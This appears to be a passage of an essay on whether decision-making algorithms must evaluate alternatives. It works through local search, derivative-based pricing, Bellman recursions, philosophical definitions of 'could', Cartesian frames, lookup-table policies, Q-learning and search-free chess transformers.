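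Suppose the program's current route goes through L, N and P, and the part before L is already as good as it can be. From L onwards, the route is worth 100. Replacing N with M gives L–M–P, which is worth 90, and replacing P with Q gives L–N–Q, which is worth 70. Every other single change also lowers the value, so the program stops. It never evaluates the best continuation, L–M–Q, which is worth 105, because reaching it requires changing two towns at once.

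This program does compare alternatives, since each neighbour is a complete route, but it leaves nearly all the other routes unexamined. Dynamic programming and alpha-beta also leave most possibilities unlisted, but they guarantee that none of those is better than the one they return. Local search stops without that guarantee. It falls well short of any requirement that an algorithm consider the relevant alternatives in some form before choosing, yet it still produces an output, often quite a good one.

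When the options vary continuously, a local search may not need to evaluate any neighbours. Take a baker who sells $a - bp$ loaves a day at a price of $p$ pounds, and who ignores costs. Daily takings are

$$R(p) = p\,(a - bp)$$

With $a = 120$ and $b = 20$, the slope of the takings at price $p$ is $120 - 40p$. A program that follows the slope might start at £1, where the slope is 80, and raise the price by one-eightieth of the slope, to £2. There the slope is 40, so the next price is £2.50, then £2.75, and so on towards £3. At each step the program calculates only the slope at the current price, not the takings at that price or any other.

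The slope summarises what nearby prices would earn, so the slope-following program does use information about alternatives. But using that information is different from supposing that the price is £2.01, computing the takings and comparing them with the takings at £2. So the claim that clever algorithms compare smaller alternatives is true of the route-changing program but only loosely true of the slope-following one.

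### Setting a derivative to zero

The baker's program doesn't need to take steps at all. The takings are highest where the slope is zero, and solving $a - 2bp = 0$ gives

$$p^{*} = \frac{a}{2b}$$

The curve has a single peak as long as $b$ is positive, so this is the best price. The program takes in $a$ and $b$, does one multiplication and one division, and returns £3. It doesn't evaluate £2 or £4. It has no candidate outputs, because it doesn't evaluate even £3: it never computes that the baker will take £180 at that price.

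I think this is a clear counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. It is also harder to dismiss than the fixed instruction "drive to San Francisco", because the pricing program returns the best price for any positive $a$ and $b$.

The program does not compare the takings at neighbouring prices, although a defender might call the derivative itself a comparison, because it is defined by comparing a function's values at neighbouring points. A defender could make the better objection that whoever derived the formula considered every price at once, and that the program merely uses the result. This is right about a program that contains only the finished formula. But a computer algebra program can receive a new formula for the takings at run time, differentiate it, and solve for the price. It then does the derivation as part of making the decision, and the derivation still involves no particular price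 other than the answer.

The same method works inside dynamic programming. Bellman considers a process in which someone has to make a decision at every instant, so the recursion becomes an equation with a maximum over the possible values of the current decision. He finds that maximum by setting a derivative to zero, so the calculation no longer includes the comparison that supported the defender's reply about the delivery map. Engineers derive some of their formulas for steering machines in a similar way.

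Bellman assumes that the maximum exists and that the functions are smooth. He also notes that limits on the decision cause trouble, because an inequality replaces the equation at the edge of the permitted range. If the law caps the price of a loaf at £2.50, the best price is the cap, where the slope isn't zero. The program also avoids comparing prices because the takings curve has a single peak. If the curve had several peaks, setting the derivative to zero would yield several prices, which the program would normally have to evaluate and compare.

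A formula can also remove the need to look ahead but still require a comparison. In another of Bellman's examples, someone owns two gold mines and one machine. Each trip into a mine either brings out a fixed fraction of the gold there or destroys the machine. The best rule is to divide the expected haul from the next trip by the chance of losing the machine, and choose the mine with the higher result. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms. A trip into the first has a 0.9 probability of success and brings out a fifth of the gold if it succeeds. A trip into the second has a 0.8 probability of success and brings out two-fifths. The expected hauls are 18 and 32 kilograms, but the ratios are 180 and 160, so the machine should go into the first mine.

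The expected totals over two trips confirm this, at 46.8 kilograms for the first mine followed by the second and 46.4 for the reverse order. The rule finds the better order without computing anything beyond the next trip. Bellman warns that it doesn't carry over to more complicated decision processes in general, and cites a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro. In those cases the owner may have to go back to the recursion.

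### When skipping an option is safe

Yudkowsky's claim is provably correct in one setting. Suppose an algorithm must choose among $n$ options, can learn an option's value only by evaluating it, and has no information about how the values are related. To always return the best option, it must evaluate all $n$. If it skips one, that option could be better or worse than all the others, and the values of the evaluated options can't rule out either case. The algorithm could therefore be wrong whether or not it returns the skipped option.

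The algorithms in this section avoid this argument because their problems have structure. On the delivery map, the most the driver can earn after reaching a town doesn't depend on how the driver got there. In chess, the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so one strong reply limits the value of a move. The baker's takings have a single peak. Each of these facts implies something about options the algorithm hasn't evaluated, as the colouring does in Yudkowsky's domino puzzle. Local search has no such fact to rely on, so it can stop at the wrong route.

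A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. An option is the best only in relation to the others, so an algorithm that *reliably* returns the best one must depend on something that rules the others out. This can be an evaluation of each option, a comparison of their parts, or a general fact about all of them, which a designer may have used before run time. The algorithm must also depend on how results vary with actions, as the baker's program does through $a$ and $b$, but it need not work out the result of any action it doesn't take. The numbers 120 and 20 imply that a price of £4 would have brought in £160, but the program never calculates that figure.

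## Defining what an agent could do by its state space

The baker could have charged £4, although the program never considered that price. On the view Aaronson's comment suggests, this is true because of the prices the baker can set and the takings each would bring in, regardless of how the program arrived at £3.

Aaronson asked only that the account include a state space independent of the algorithm, so the algorithm could still matter in other ways. A stronger thesis is that *only* the state space matters, so the agent's procedure adds nothing to a list of the states, the available actions and their results. Computer scientists, philosophers and linguists have developed several definitions of "could" along these lines, and these definitions conflict even in simple cases.

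Take a hiker at the top of a sea cliff who would never jump off it. At high tide there is deep water at the foot of the cliff, and at low tide there are rocks. It is now low tide, but mist hides the sea.

### Actions as part of the model

The simplest definition comes from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, a set $A(s)$ of actions available in each state $s$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If the model does not record the tide, the hiker's position might look like this:

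$$A(\text{edge}) = \{\text{step back},\ \text{jump}\}, \qquad P(\text{water} \mid \text{edge}, \text{jump}) = P(\text{rocks} \mid \text{edge}, \text{jump}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The hiker could jump, because jumping is in $A(\text{edge})$, and could end up on the rocks, because some policy leads there with nonzero probability. The hiker's actual policy, which is to step back every time, determines what the hiker will do but is not part of the model. What the hiker could do depends on the model, not on that policy or on whether the hiker ever thinks about jumping.

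This definition is clear because it takes the list of actions as given. Whoever builds the model puts "jump" on the list and leaves "fly" off it. Similarly, the route planner marked every road out of a town as available without further checks. Neither Yudkowsky's account nor this one explains what makes the most basic actions available.

### One physical future, several for the agent

List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, offers an explanation of where the options come from. He models the world as a system that moves through a state space. A history $h$ assigns a state to each time, and $h_t$ is the part of the history up to time $t$. Under physical determinism, any two possible histories that agree up to some time agree for ever:

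$$h_t = h'_t \ \Rightarrow\ h = h'$$

List then groups the physical states into *agential states*. Physical states belong to the same agential state if they have the same description in the terms of psychology and decision theory, which cover beliefs, desires and large-scale surroundings. An action is *agentially possible* at time $t$ if some possible history of agential states matches the actual one up to $t$ and contains the action afterwards.

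Suppose that, up to noon, two physical histories differ only in the positions of a few molecules in the hiker's brain. In both, the hiker has the same beliefs and wishes and stands on the same cliff. After noon, the hiker steps back in one history and jumps in the other. Each physical history has only one continuation, but the agential history they share up to noon has two, so the hiker could jump.

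This condition requires that at least one physical state that fits the hiker's agential state lead to a jump. If the hiker's horror of falling is so strong that every such state leads to stepping back, jumping is not agentially possible, even though the hiker's legs work normally. Yudkowsky, by contrast, holds that the man on the cliff in his example could jump, because he would if he wanted to. List rejects that reading of "could". He holds that people are unable to do something if a deep obsession prevents them from even trying, and he accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would remove the ability to do otherwise.

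He doubts that human psychology is deterministic, since genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in what people do. He also distinguishes what is possible for an agent from what is rational or what the agent endorses. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other, recanting was still possible for him, but it would have betrayed his beliefs. Jumping may likewise be possible for the hiker, even though it goes against everything the hiker wants.

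List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, answers the objection that the branching only reflects ignorance of the exact physical state. He argues that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level of description, and that it would be arbitrary to treat one level as the real one. For example, a higher temperature raises the probability of a thunderstorm even if every air molecule moves deterministically. Other critics accept the two levels but deny that an agent can have alternatives if the physical level is deterministic. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues for this using a probabilistic model built on List's assumptions. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* presents an "atomic slit case" in which physical information bears on what an agent can do. These criticisms are aimed at List's defence of free will, so a modeller who only wants to know which futures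 a coarse description leaves open can use his definition whichever side is right.

### What would happen if the agent tried

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) starts from ordinary sentences about ability. An old proposal is that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The standard counterexample is Larry, whose phobia of red candy is so strong that nothing could induce him to take a piece. In the nearest situation where he tries to take one, he presumably doesn't have the phobia, so he succeeds. The proposal therefore implies that he can take the candy, which seems wrong.

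Mandelkern and his co-authors add a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that are *practically available* to the agent:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{for some } A \in \mathcal{A},\ \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would } \varphi$$

As a rough guide, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing or not doing $\varphi$. Larry could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so taking it isn't in the set of practically available actions, and he can't do it. By the same reasoning, the hiker can't jump.

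The set also depends on the conversation. Suppose John turns down a dinner invitation, saying he is "not able" to come because he is going to a film. His friend can truthfully reply that he is able to come, because he could skip the film. Her reply puts dinner back in the set. Similarly, someone explaining why the cliff needs a fence could put jumping back in the set, and it would then be true that the hiker can jump.

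What an agent could reasonably decide depends on what the agent knows. Lizzie has one chance to press one of a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press any button, but it isn't clearly true that she can win the prize. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins can truthfully say that she can, because the bystander is going by the facts rather than by what Lizzie knows. So on the ordinary reading, ability depends partly on the agent's mind, though not on which options the agent considers. This definition is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than a fixed list of actions is.

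Another example is a problem for the Markov decision process. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, might hit the bullseye on her next throw, but Mandelkern and colleagues point out that "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" is not clearly true when she says it. A definition that requires only a probability above zero includes everything that can happen to Susie, which is more than she is able to do.

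Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that conditional definitions assume part of what they are meant to explain. They imagine Mari, who has Larry's phobia but whose therapist has convinced her that she doesn't have it. She could reasonably decide to take the candy, yet she can't even try. Judging what she can do by the facts of her situation gives the right answer, but those facts already include which basic actions she is able to perform.

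Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity and say they aim to clarify the concept, not to reduce it to something else. Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, makes the assumption openly by starting from decision theory's notion of an option. That is reasonable for a theory of what "can" means, but it leaves Knecht's complaint about "reachable" partly unanswered, because these definitions explain complicated abilities in terms of simpler ones.

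### An agent as a set of options

Scott Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, makes that starting point the foundation of a mathematical theory. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent can choose to be, a set $E$ of ways the environment can be, and a function that takes an option $a$ and an environment $e$ to a possible world $a \cdot e$. The agent is nothing more than the set $A$. The hiker's frame has two options, two environments and four possible worlds:

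| | High tide | Low tide |
|---|---|---|
| **Step back** | on the path, tide high | on the path, tide low |
| **Jump** | in the water | on the rocks |

An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds $X$ if some row lies entirely inside $X$:

$$\exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E:\ \ a \cdot e \in X$$

An agent can *prevent* $X$ if some row lies entirely outside $X$, and it *controls* $X$ if it can both ensure and prevent $X$. The hiker controls whether there is a jump, since one row contains only jumps and the other contains none. The hiker can prevent a landing on the rocks but can't ensure one, because at high tide a jump ends in the water. These definitions apply even if the hiker has not thought about jumping or has no brain.

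The same table shows how the other definitions differ if we ignore the restriction to practically available actions. The actual environment, $e_0$, is low tide. A result $X$ can happen if *some* option leads to it in *some* environment. Trying something would bring $X$ about if some option leads to it in $e_0$. The agent can ensure $X$ only if some option leads to it in *every* environment. A landing in the water meets only the first condition and a landing on the rocks meets the first two, so the hiker can ensure neither.

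Ensuring is too strict a standard for everyday uses of "could." Mandelkern and colleagues describe a skilled golfer, Jones, who misses an easy shot because of a freak gust of wind but would have made it if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. People still say he could have made the shot. He couldn't have ensured it, because the same aim would presumably have missed without the gust. Garrabrant's definition would be more useful to an engineer who needs a guarantee.

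Garrabrant defines observation in terms of an agent's options, without mentioning sensors or computation. An agent can observe whether the tide is high if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first in high-tide worlds and the second in all others. The hiker in the mist has no such option. On a clear day, the frame would have two extra rows, "jump only at high tide" and "jump only at low tide", so the hiker could observe the tide.

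Therefore, no agent can observe a fact it controls. To observe whether there is a jump, the hiker would need an option that amounts to stepping back if there is a jump and jumping if there isn't, and no option can do that.

### Who chooses the states?

All these definitions depend on how someone describes the agent's situation rather than on the agent's algorithm. Adding detail to the description can remove options. If the hiker's Markov decision process specifies that the tide is low, the probability of landing in the water falls from one half to zero, so the hiker can no longer end up there under that description.

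A state that includes every detail leaves a deterministic agent only one option. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, discuss and reject the principle that an agent can do something only if doing it could follow from the actual past under the actual laws of nature. Under that principle, the hiker in a deterministic world can only step back. Likewise, a state that records just the fruit-and-cliff program's code and input allows only the move to the right. A state space that gives a deterministic agent several options must therefore leave out some of what determines its choice. In a deterministic world, the space needs to be independent of the algorithm, as Aaronson wanted.

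Describing worlds in less detail can also reduce an agent's options. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) shows how to move from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one, and treats two rows with identical entries as the same act. If the coarser worlds record only the tide, "step back" and "jump" both produce the row "high, low", so the hiker has a single option.

The choice of environments matters just as much. Suppose someone adds a column for the possibility that a closed road kept the hiker at home. Both rows now contain the world "at home". No set that includes this world is preventable, and no set that excludes it is ensurable, so the hiker controls nothing. Garrabrant gives a similar example with a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. He proposes asking what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor, but someone still has to decide which assumptions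 to make.

List borrows an idea from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argues that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. If determinism is true, Brutus could have spared Caesar in view of his capacities as an agent, but not in view of the whole physical history of the world. This dependence on context is less of a problem for "could" than it sounds, because once speakers have settled what to hold fixed, the answer depends on facts about the agent and its surroundings, and speakers can be wrong about it. Knowles's *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* argues that philosophers have underestimated how much this dependence can do to reconcile determinism with the ability to do otherwise.

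The choice of grain is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what the agent *should* do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild recall the statistician Leonard Savage's question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is also the best in a fuller one. For example, if a fire were closing in on the hiker, jumping might be the best action in a model that leaves out the tide and the worst in one that includes it.

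### Could a planet have gone elsewhere?

A planet also has a state space, made up of its possible positions and velocities, and the definitions don't rule it out as an agent. A modeller can list several "actions" for a planet in a Markov decision process, even if it only ever takes one. If someone rounds the planet's position to the nearest million kilometres, two orbits that begin in the same rounded state can later separate, so its coarse histories branch as the hiker's do. Swapping the rows and columns of a Cartesian frame produces another legitimate frame, in which the tide is an agent with two options, high and low, and the hiker is its environment.

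Silas Barta raised this difficulty in 2009 while discussing Anna Salamon's question of why anyone would build agents that consider what they could do. He wrote that he could describe any object in terms of "could" and "should" without making the description much more complicated. A planet "should" move as gravity requires, and it "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different masses or positions. He therefore couldn't see what it would mean for an agent *not* to have these concepts.

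Wei Dai answered that an agent is an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. Finding out whether something is an agent requires looking at its internal dynamics. A planet isn't an agent, because it does no computation that could be interpreted as evaluating several choices.

Barta was not convinced. Yudkowsky had claimed that the laws of physics can be found in a single pebble, and those laws describe what would happen under many different conditions, so Barta thought that a planet must in some sense contain many possible consequences. But a planet governed by a general law still follows one orbit, without computing the others.

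Barta gave a good reason for resisting his own conclusion. When someone suggested that the right decoding could find any pattern of information processing in a rock, he replied that the decoding would have to grow with the computation, so the rock would contribute nothing. Similarly, an interpreter who found an evaluation of alternative orbits in a planet would have to supply that evaluation. Barta didn't extend his argument to planets, because he thought it took less to be an agent by Salamon's definition than to be a computer.

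Vladimir Nesov doubted that anyone could make precise the judgement that people run Dai's kind of computation and trees don't, more than he disputed the judgement itself. He compared a tree with a person who has just died and can no longer affect anything. The two now have the same influence on the world and differ only in their internal structure. Dai replied that, until the brain decays, someone could in theory still retrieve the algorithm that the person had been running. Nesov wanted a theory that rigorously explained which things run this kind of computation.

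Nesov is right that Dai's definition doesn't draw a precise line, but a vague line can still separate a hiker from a planet. A bigger problem is that Dai also defined "could" as the set of actions an agent considers while deciding, which brings back Aaronson's objection. One could keep only half of Dai's answer, using the hiker's internal workings to determine whether the hiker is an agent and the state space to determine what the hiker could do. Dai's test would still exclude the baker's pricing program, because the program evaluates no candidate prices, whereas a test based on behaviour might well include it.

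List's test is whether we must treat a system as an agent to explain its behaviour. It correctly excludes the planet, because gravity explains a planet's orbit without assuming that the planet has options, whereas we can't explain why people vote or keep appointments without assuming that they have options. But the test adds a requirement that is not part of the branching histories.

### From the options to the action

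The stronger thesis, that only the state space matters, looks most plausible when the model includes rewards. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards of a Markov decision process determine which actions are best, regardless of the method used to find them. If an agent always takes the best action and there are no ties, an observer can predict its behaviour without knowing its algorithm. Economists often predict people's choices in this way.

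The prediction fails when agents don't find the best option. On the delivery map, local search stopped at a worse route than the one dynamic programming found. Both programs had the same towns, roads and fees, so the difference came entirely from their procedures.

Theorists of options mostly accept this limit. Garrabrant presents his frames as a theory of what agents could do, to which someone can later add facts about what they actually do. List explains a choice in three parts. The agent has several options, processes them in some way, and picks one that its mental state more or less supports. The processing can be slow and deliberate or fast and spontaneous. A state space supplies only the first of these parts, the options. It has the same row for "jump" whether a hiker pictures the fall before stepping back or steps back by reflex.

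## Controllers, lookup tables and chess networks that act without searching

A hiker who steps back from a cliff by reflex is acting as what Drescher calls a *situation-action machine*. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview in Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains the term by imagining someone who carries a list in their wallet. When an important decision comes up, they find the matching situation on the list and take the action listed for it, without knowing why. A *choice machine* instead predicts the outcome of each action it considers and acts on how much it values each outcome. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) also calls a choice machine "prediction-value machinery". The searching fruit-and-cliff program is a choice machine, and the one-line rule is a situation-action machine.

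The entries on a situation-action machine's list can be as good as the best planner's answers, although the wallet example makes such machines sound crude. Engineers have built machines this way for decades.

### A controller that multiplies once

Suppose a cart stands $x$ metres from a mark on a track. Each second a motor moves it by $u$ metres, so its next position is $x + u$. Being away from the mark costs $x^2$ per second, and moving costs $u^2$. The controller has to keep the total cost over all future seconds as low as possible:

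$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(x_t^2 + u_t^2\right), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$$

If the cart starts ten metres away and returns in a single move, the total is 100 + 100 = 200. If it halves the distance every second, the total is about 166.7. There are infinitely many other ways to bring it back.

An engineer can find the best one with Bellman's recursion. Suppose that the lowest achievable cost from position $x$ is $px^2$ for some number $p$. Then

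$$px^2 = \min_u \left[x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x$. Substituting this back gives a simple case of what engineers call the *Riccati equation*:

$$p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}, \quad \text{or} \quad p^2 - p - 1 = 0$$

The positive solution is $p \approx 1.618$, so the best move is

$$u = -0.618x$$

When the cart is ten metres from the mark, the controller moves it 6.18 metres closer. The total cost is 161.8, and no other sequence of moves has a lower one. At run time the controller reads $x$ and multiplies once. It does not compare possible values of $u$, although $u$ could be any real number.

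The baker's formula also picked the best option from a continuum, but the baker made only one decision. The cart's first move is best partly because of how the cart will move afterward, yet the controller computes neither those later moves nor where the cart will be one second from now.

The controller therefore cannot adjust its rule when something changes. If a mechanic fits a motor four times as strong, the next position becomes $x + 4u$. The old rule then sends the cart from 10 metres on one side of the mark to 14.7 on the other, then to 21.7 on the first side, and so on, further out each time. Solving the equation again for the new motor gives $u = -0.236x$, which brings the cart back almost at once. A more elaborate controller could measure the motor's strength and solve the equation itself, much as the computer algebra program could for the baker. It would need to represent how the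 motor affects the cart, which the single number 0.618 does not.

### How long the list gets

The cart's rule covers every position because it is a formula. Without a formula, a situation-action machine needs a *lookup table* with a separate entry for each situation. An agent with $n$ on/off sensors can face $2^n$ situations, so the table grows as fast as the number of routes along the winding ledge. With three hundred sensors, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

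In the late 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers argued about whether this growth ruled out an approach to planning. Marcel Schoppers had proposed *universal plans*, which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines as functions from states to actions. A universal plan is therefore a policy. It gives the next action for whatever state the agent is in, whereas the route planner produced a sequence of actions.

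Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the lookup table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if one ignores the computation needed to fill it in. An agent therefore has to do some inference at run time, before it acts.

He supported this with a counting argument. For example, ten on-off sensors can distinguish 1,024 situations, and with two actions available in each, there are $2^{1024}$ possible policies. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one policy in 16 million has a program that short. Writing out the whole table takes only 1,024 bits, so the shortest program for almost every policy is about as long as its table.

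This is correct, but designers don't want a policy drawn at random. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) relies largely on the fact that planning problems have structure. It describes universal plans as stored reactions to *classes* of situations, so one entry can cover many situations. The agent uses more memory and spends less time deciding. Schoppers thought both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, but was willing to use more memory than Ginsberg was.

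David Chapman also replied to Ginsberg, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He described a program called Blockhead that efficiently solves the "fruitcake problem", which Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans. A simple stacking task shows how a short rule can replace an enormous table. Suppose a robot has to stack nine labelled blocks in a given order. The blocks can start in 4,596,553 different arrangements of towers, and a table would need an entry for each. The robot could instead follow this rule:

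- If a block is in the way, on top of either the finished part of the tower or the next block needed, put it on the table.
- Otherwise, add the next block to the tower.

The rule uses only the current arrangement and never computes what a different move would lead to. It always finishes the tower, though not always in the fewest moves.

In the same issue, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished two kinds of reactive plan. Pure plans specify an action for every situation, while cached plans cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's counting argument is a much stronger objection to pure plans than to cached ones. Many chess programs combine a cache with search, playing their first moves from a stored book of openings and searching once the game leaves the book.

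### Scores without consequences

A machine can also learn its list from experience, and researchers distinguish two ways of doing this. In *model-based learning*, the machine learns or is given a world model and uses it to work out which actions are good. In *model-free learning*, it adjusts scores or a policy directly from the results of its past actions, without predicting which state an action leads to.

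The delivery map shows the difference. Suppose a driver has no map but keeps a score $Q$ for every road, which estimates the fee for that road plus everything the driver can earn afterwards. After each road, the driver moves its score halfway towards the fee just received plus the highest score at the next town:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

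Here $s$ is the town, $a$ the road, $r$ the fee and $s'$ the next town. Suppose the score for the road from L to M is 85. The driver takes it, earns 30, and arrives at M, where the highest score is 75. Adding the fee to that score gives 105, and the old score moves halfway towards it, to 95. With enough practice on every road, the scores settle at the values that dynamic programming found, including 105 for the road from L to M and 100 for the road from L to N.

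A driver at L then takes the road with the higher score. Like the stored scores for the fruit and the cliff, such a *learned action value* doesn't represent what the action leads to. The score of 100 doesn't include the information that N leads to P, or that P leads to the destination.

Now suppose the fee from M to Q drops from 50 to 10. A planner with a corrected map works out that going through M is worth only 90 and switches to N immediately. The driver who uses scores still goes to M and takes the road to Q. The low fee reduces the score for that road but not for the road from L to M. That score falls, to 97.5, only after the driver goes to M again on the next trip. The driver switches to N on the third trip.

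Some learners don't store scores of this kind. For each road, a driver might store only a tendency to take it, which grows after a profitable day on that road and shrinks after a poor one. When choosing, the driver takes the road with the strongest tendency. These tendencies rank the roads, but the driver stores no estimate of what any road would earn.

The terms *model-free* and *model-based* describe how a system learns, which need not match how it decides. For example, a model-based program could use a map to compute every score in advance, then look up the scores at run time without searching.

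### Chess at grandmaster level

Chess is a much harder test than the delivery map, since nobody has a formula for the best move and a complete table would be far too large to store. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained *transformers*, the kind of neural network that chatbots use, to play without an explicit search. They collected positions from ten million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, then estimated the chance of winning for each legal move in each position, taking a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

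The researchers built three kinds of player from these data. The puzzle scores in the table come from small versions with nine million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Version | What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | The chance of winning after a given move | It runs the network on every legal move and returns the one with the highest score | 83.3% |
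| State-value | The chance of winning from a given position | It works out the position after every legal move, runs the network on each, and returns the move that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% |
| Move-copying | The move Stockfish would choose | It runs the network once and returns the legal move with the highest probability | 65.7% |

The state-value version does search, but only one move deep, because it uses the rules of chess to generate each next position. The action-value version compares all legal moves without generating the positions they lead to. The move-copying version gives each move a probability without estimating how the game would go after it.

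The action-value network had 15.3 billion examples to learn from, and the other two had about 530 million. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that the extra examples explained the action-value network's lead in the last column. That lead is therefore weak evidence that comparing the value of alternatives makes a player stronger.

The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also got every move right in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

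The network still played much worse than Stockfish, the program used to train it. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with the time limit used for the training data. A gap that large means that the network would score less than a tenth of the points in a match between them. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, provides a cleaner comparison because it can play with or without search. Without search, its better network was rated 2418. A search of 400 simulations per move raised the program's rating to 2858.

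Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from choosing each move using only the current board. Without the earlier moves, it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which lets the opponent claim a draw. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning. If several moves all score near 100 per cent, nothing keeps the network on one plan, and it may alternate between plans until it makes a mistake. In one game, a small version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three.

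Ruoss and colleagues patched both problems. Their program checked whether its next move would cause a repetition. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, it used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice. The version that people played on Lichess therefore used a search engine, but only to finish games it had practically won.

"Without search" means that no program around the network generates and compares lines of play. The network's own layers could still carry out some of the steps of a search, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some chess networks. Ruoss and colleagues found that, among networks with the same number of parameters, more layers helped up to a point. Those with two and four layers solved 55 and 41 per cent of puzzles, while those with eight, sixteen or thirty-two solved about 80 per cent.

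Search-free players have improved since then. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) introduced a network designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it plays better than their own network at a similar size and uses less computation. In one test position it found the only move that draws and recognised a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Fortresses are hard to recognise for a program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, because the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line.

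By April 2026, the leading chess network that plays without search was probably BT4, from the Leela project. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes it as playing at grandmaster level with only its policy network, which runs once per move. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, but this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength because grandmasters are far stronger than that player. BT4 is a better example for the present question than the 2024 action-value network, because the older network has to run once for every legal move.

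The strongest chess programs still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine and uses it to train a search-free network. A program can play chess better than nearly everyone alive without searching, but search still helps against other machines.

### Did the search just happen earlier?

A defender of Yudkowsky's claim can reply that all these systems use the results of a search done by someone or something else. Silas Barta made this argument in the 2009 discussion of Salamon's question. He imagined a chess program that picks moves from fixed conditions, such as where a bishop stands and how many pawns are in the way. He argued that such a program could play well only if an earlier process had found regularities in the game by interacting with it, so a good instant evaluator contains the results of past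 simulations. Barta suspected that people are mostly like this too, with evolution as the earlier process.

Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He wrote that an agent is a highly compressed representation of what amounts to a lookup table, and he saw no important distinction between an agent and any other jumble of wires.

The 2024 chess network fits Barta's description almost perfectly, since 24 years' worth of searching went into its training data. But it can't be storing the answers one by one, because that data contained about 57 scored moves for every parameter. It also plays well in positions that Stockfish never scored for it. Training must have given it some general way of judging positions, which is the compression Nesov meant. Compression matters more than he suggests, because a lookup table with the same policy would be impossible to build.

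The cart fits less well. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) describes a designer's task as producing a machine that causes the desired effects in its environment over time. A designer can do that by searching, but the engineer who solved the Riccati equation used algebra. The engineer had to know that a move of $u$ takes the cart to $x + u$, so the design depended on the consequences of actions, but it did not require anyone to try out candidate moves before or during run time.

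Evolution and model-free learning work by trial and error with real actions. Reason's *Freedom Evolves*, a review of Dennett's book, describes amoebas, birds and most other animals as situation-action machines that got their rules from natural selection. Amoebas that moved towards poison died, and nothing had to predict their deaths. The driver with the scores likewise learned about the lower fee by earning less. One can call this search, but the rejected options are things that earlier amoebas did, or that the driver did last week, rather than counterfactual outputs.

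A good policy could arise by luck. The fruit-and-cliff world has two layouts and two moves, so there are four possible tables, and a random pick has a one-in-four chance of being the right one. With ten binary sensors and only one good table, the chance is one in $2^{1024}$. Barta's argument is therefore best read as a claim about probability: a good policy for a large and varied domain almost certainly came from a process that was sensitive to consequences, though this is not logically necessary. Garrabrant has conjectured a more general connection between agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure.

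Even if the reply is right about where good policies come from, accepting it means giving up Yudkowsky's original claim, which was about run time. If an earlier search is enough, the algorithm that returns the action doesn't have to search. The cart's controller does the same multiplication whether the engineer arrived at 0.618 by algebra, by testing a thousand numbers, or by a typing error.

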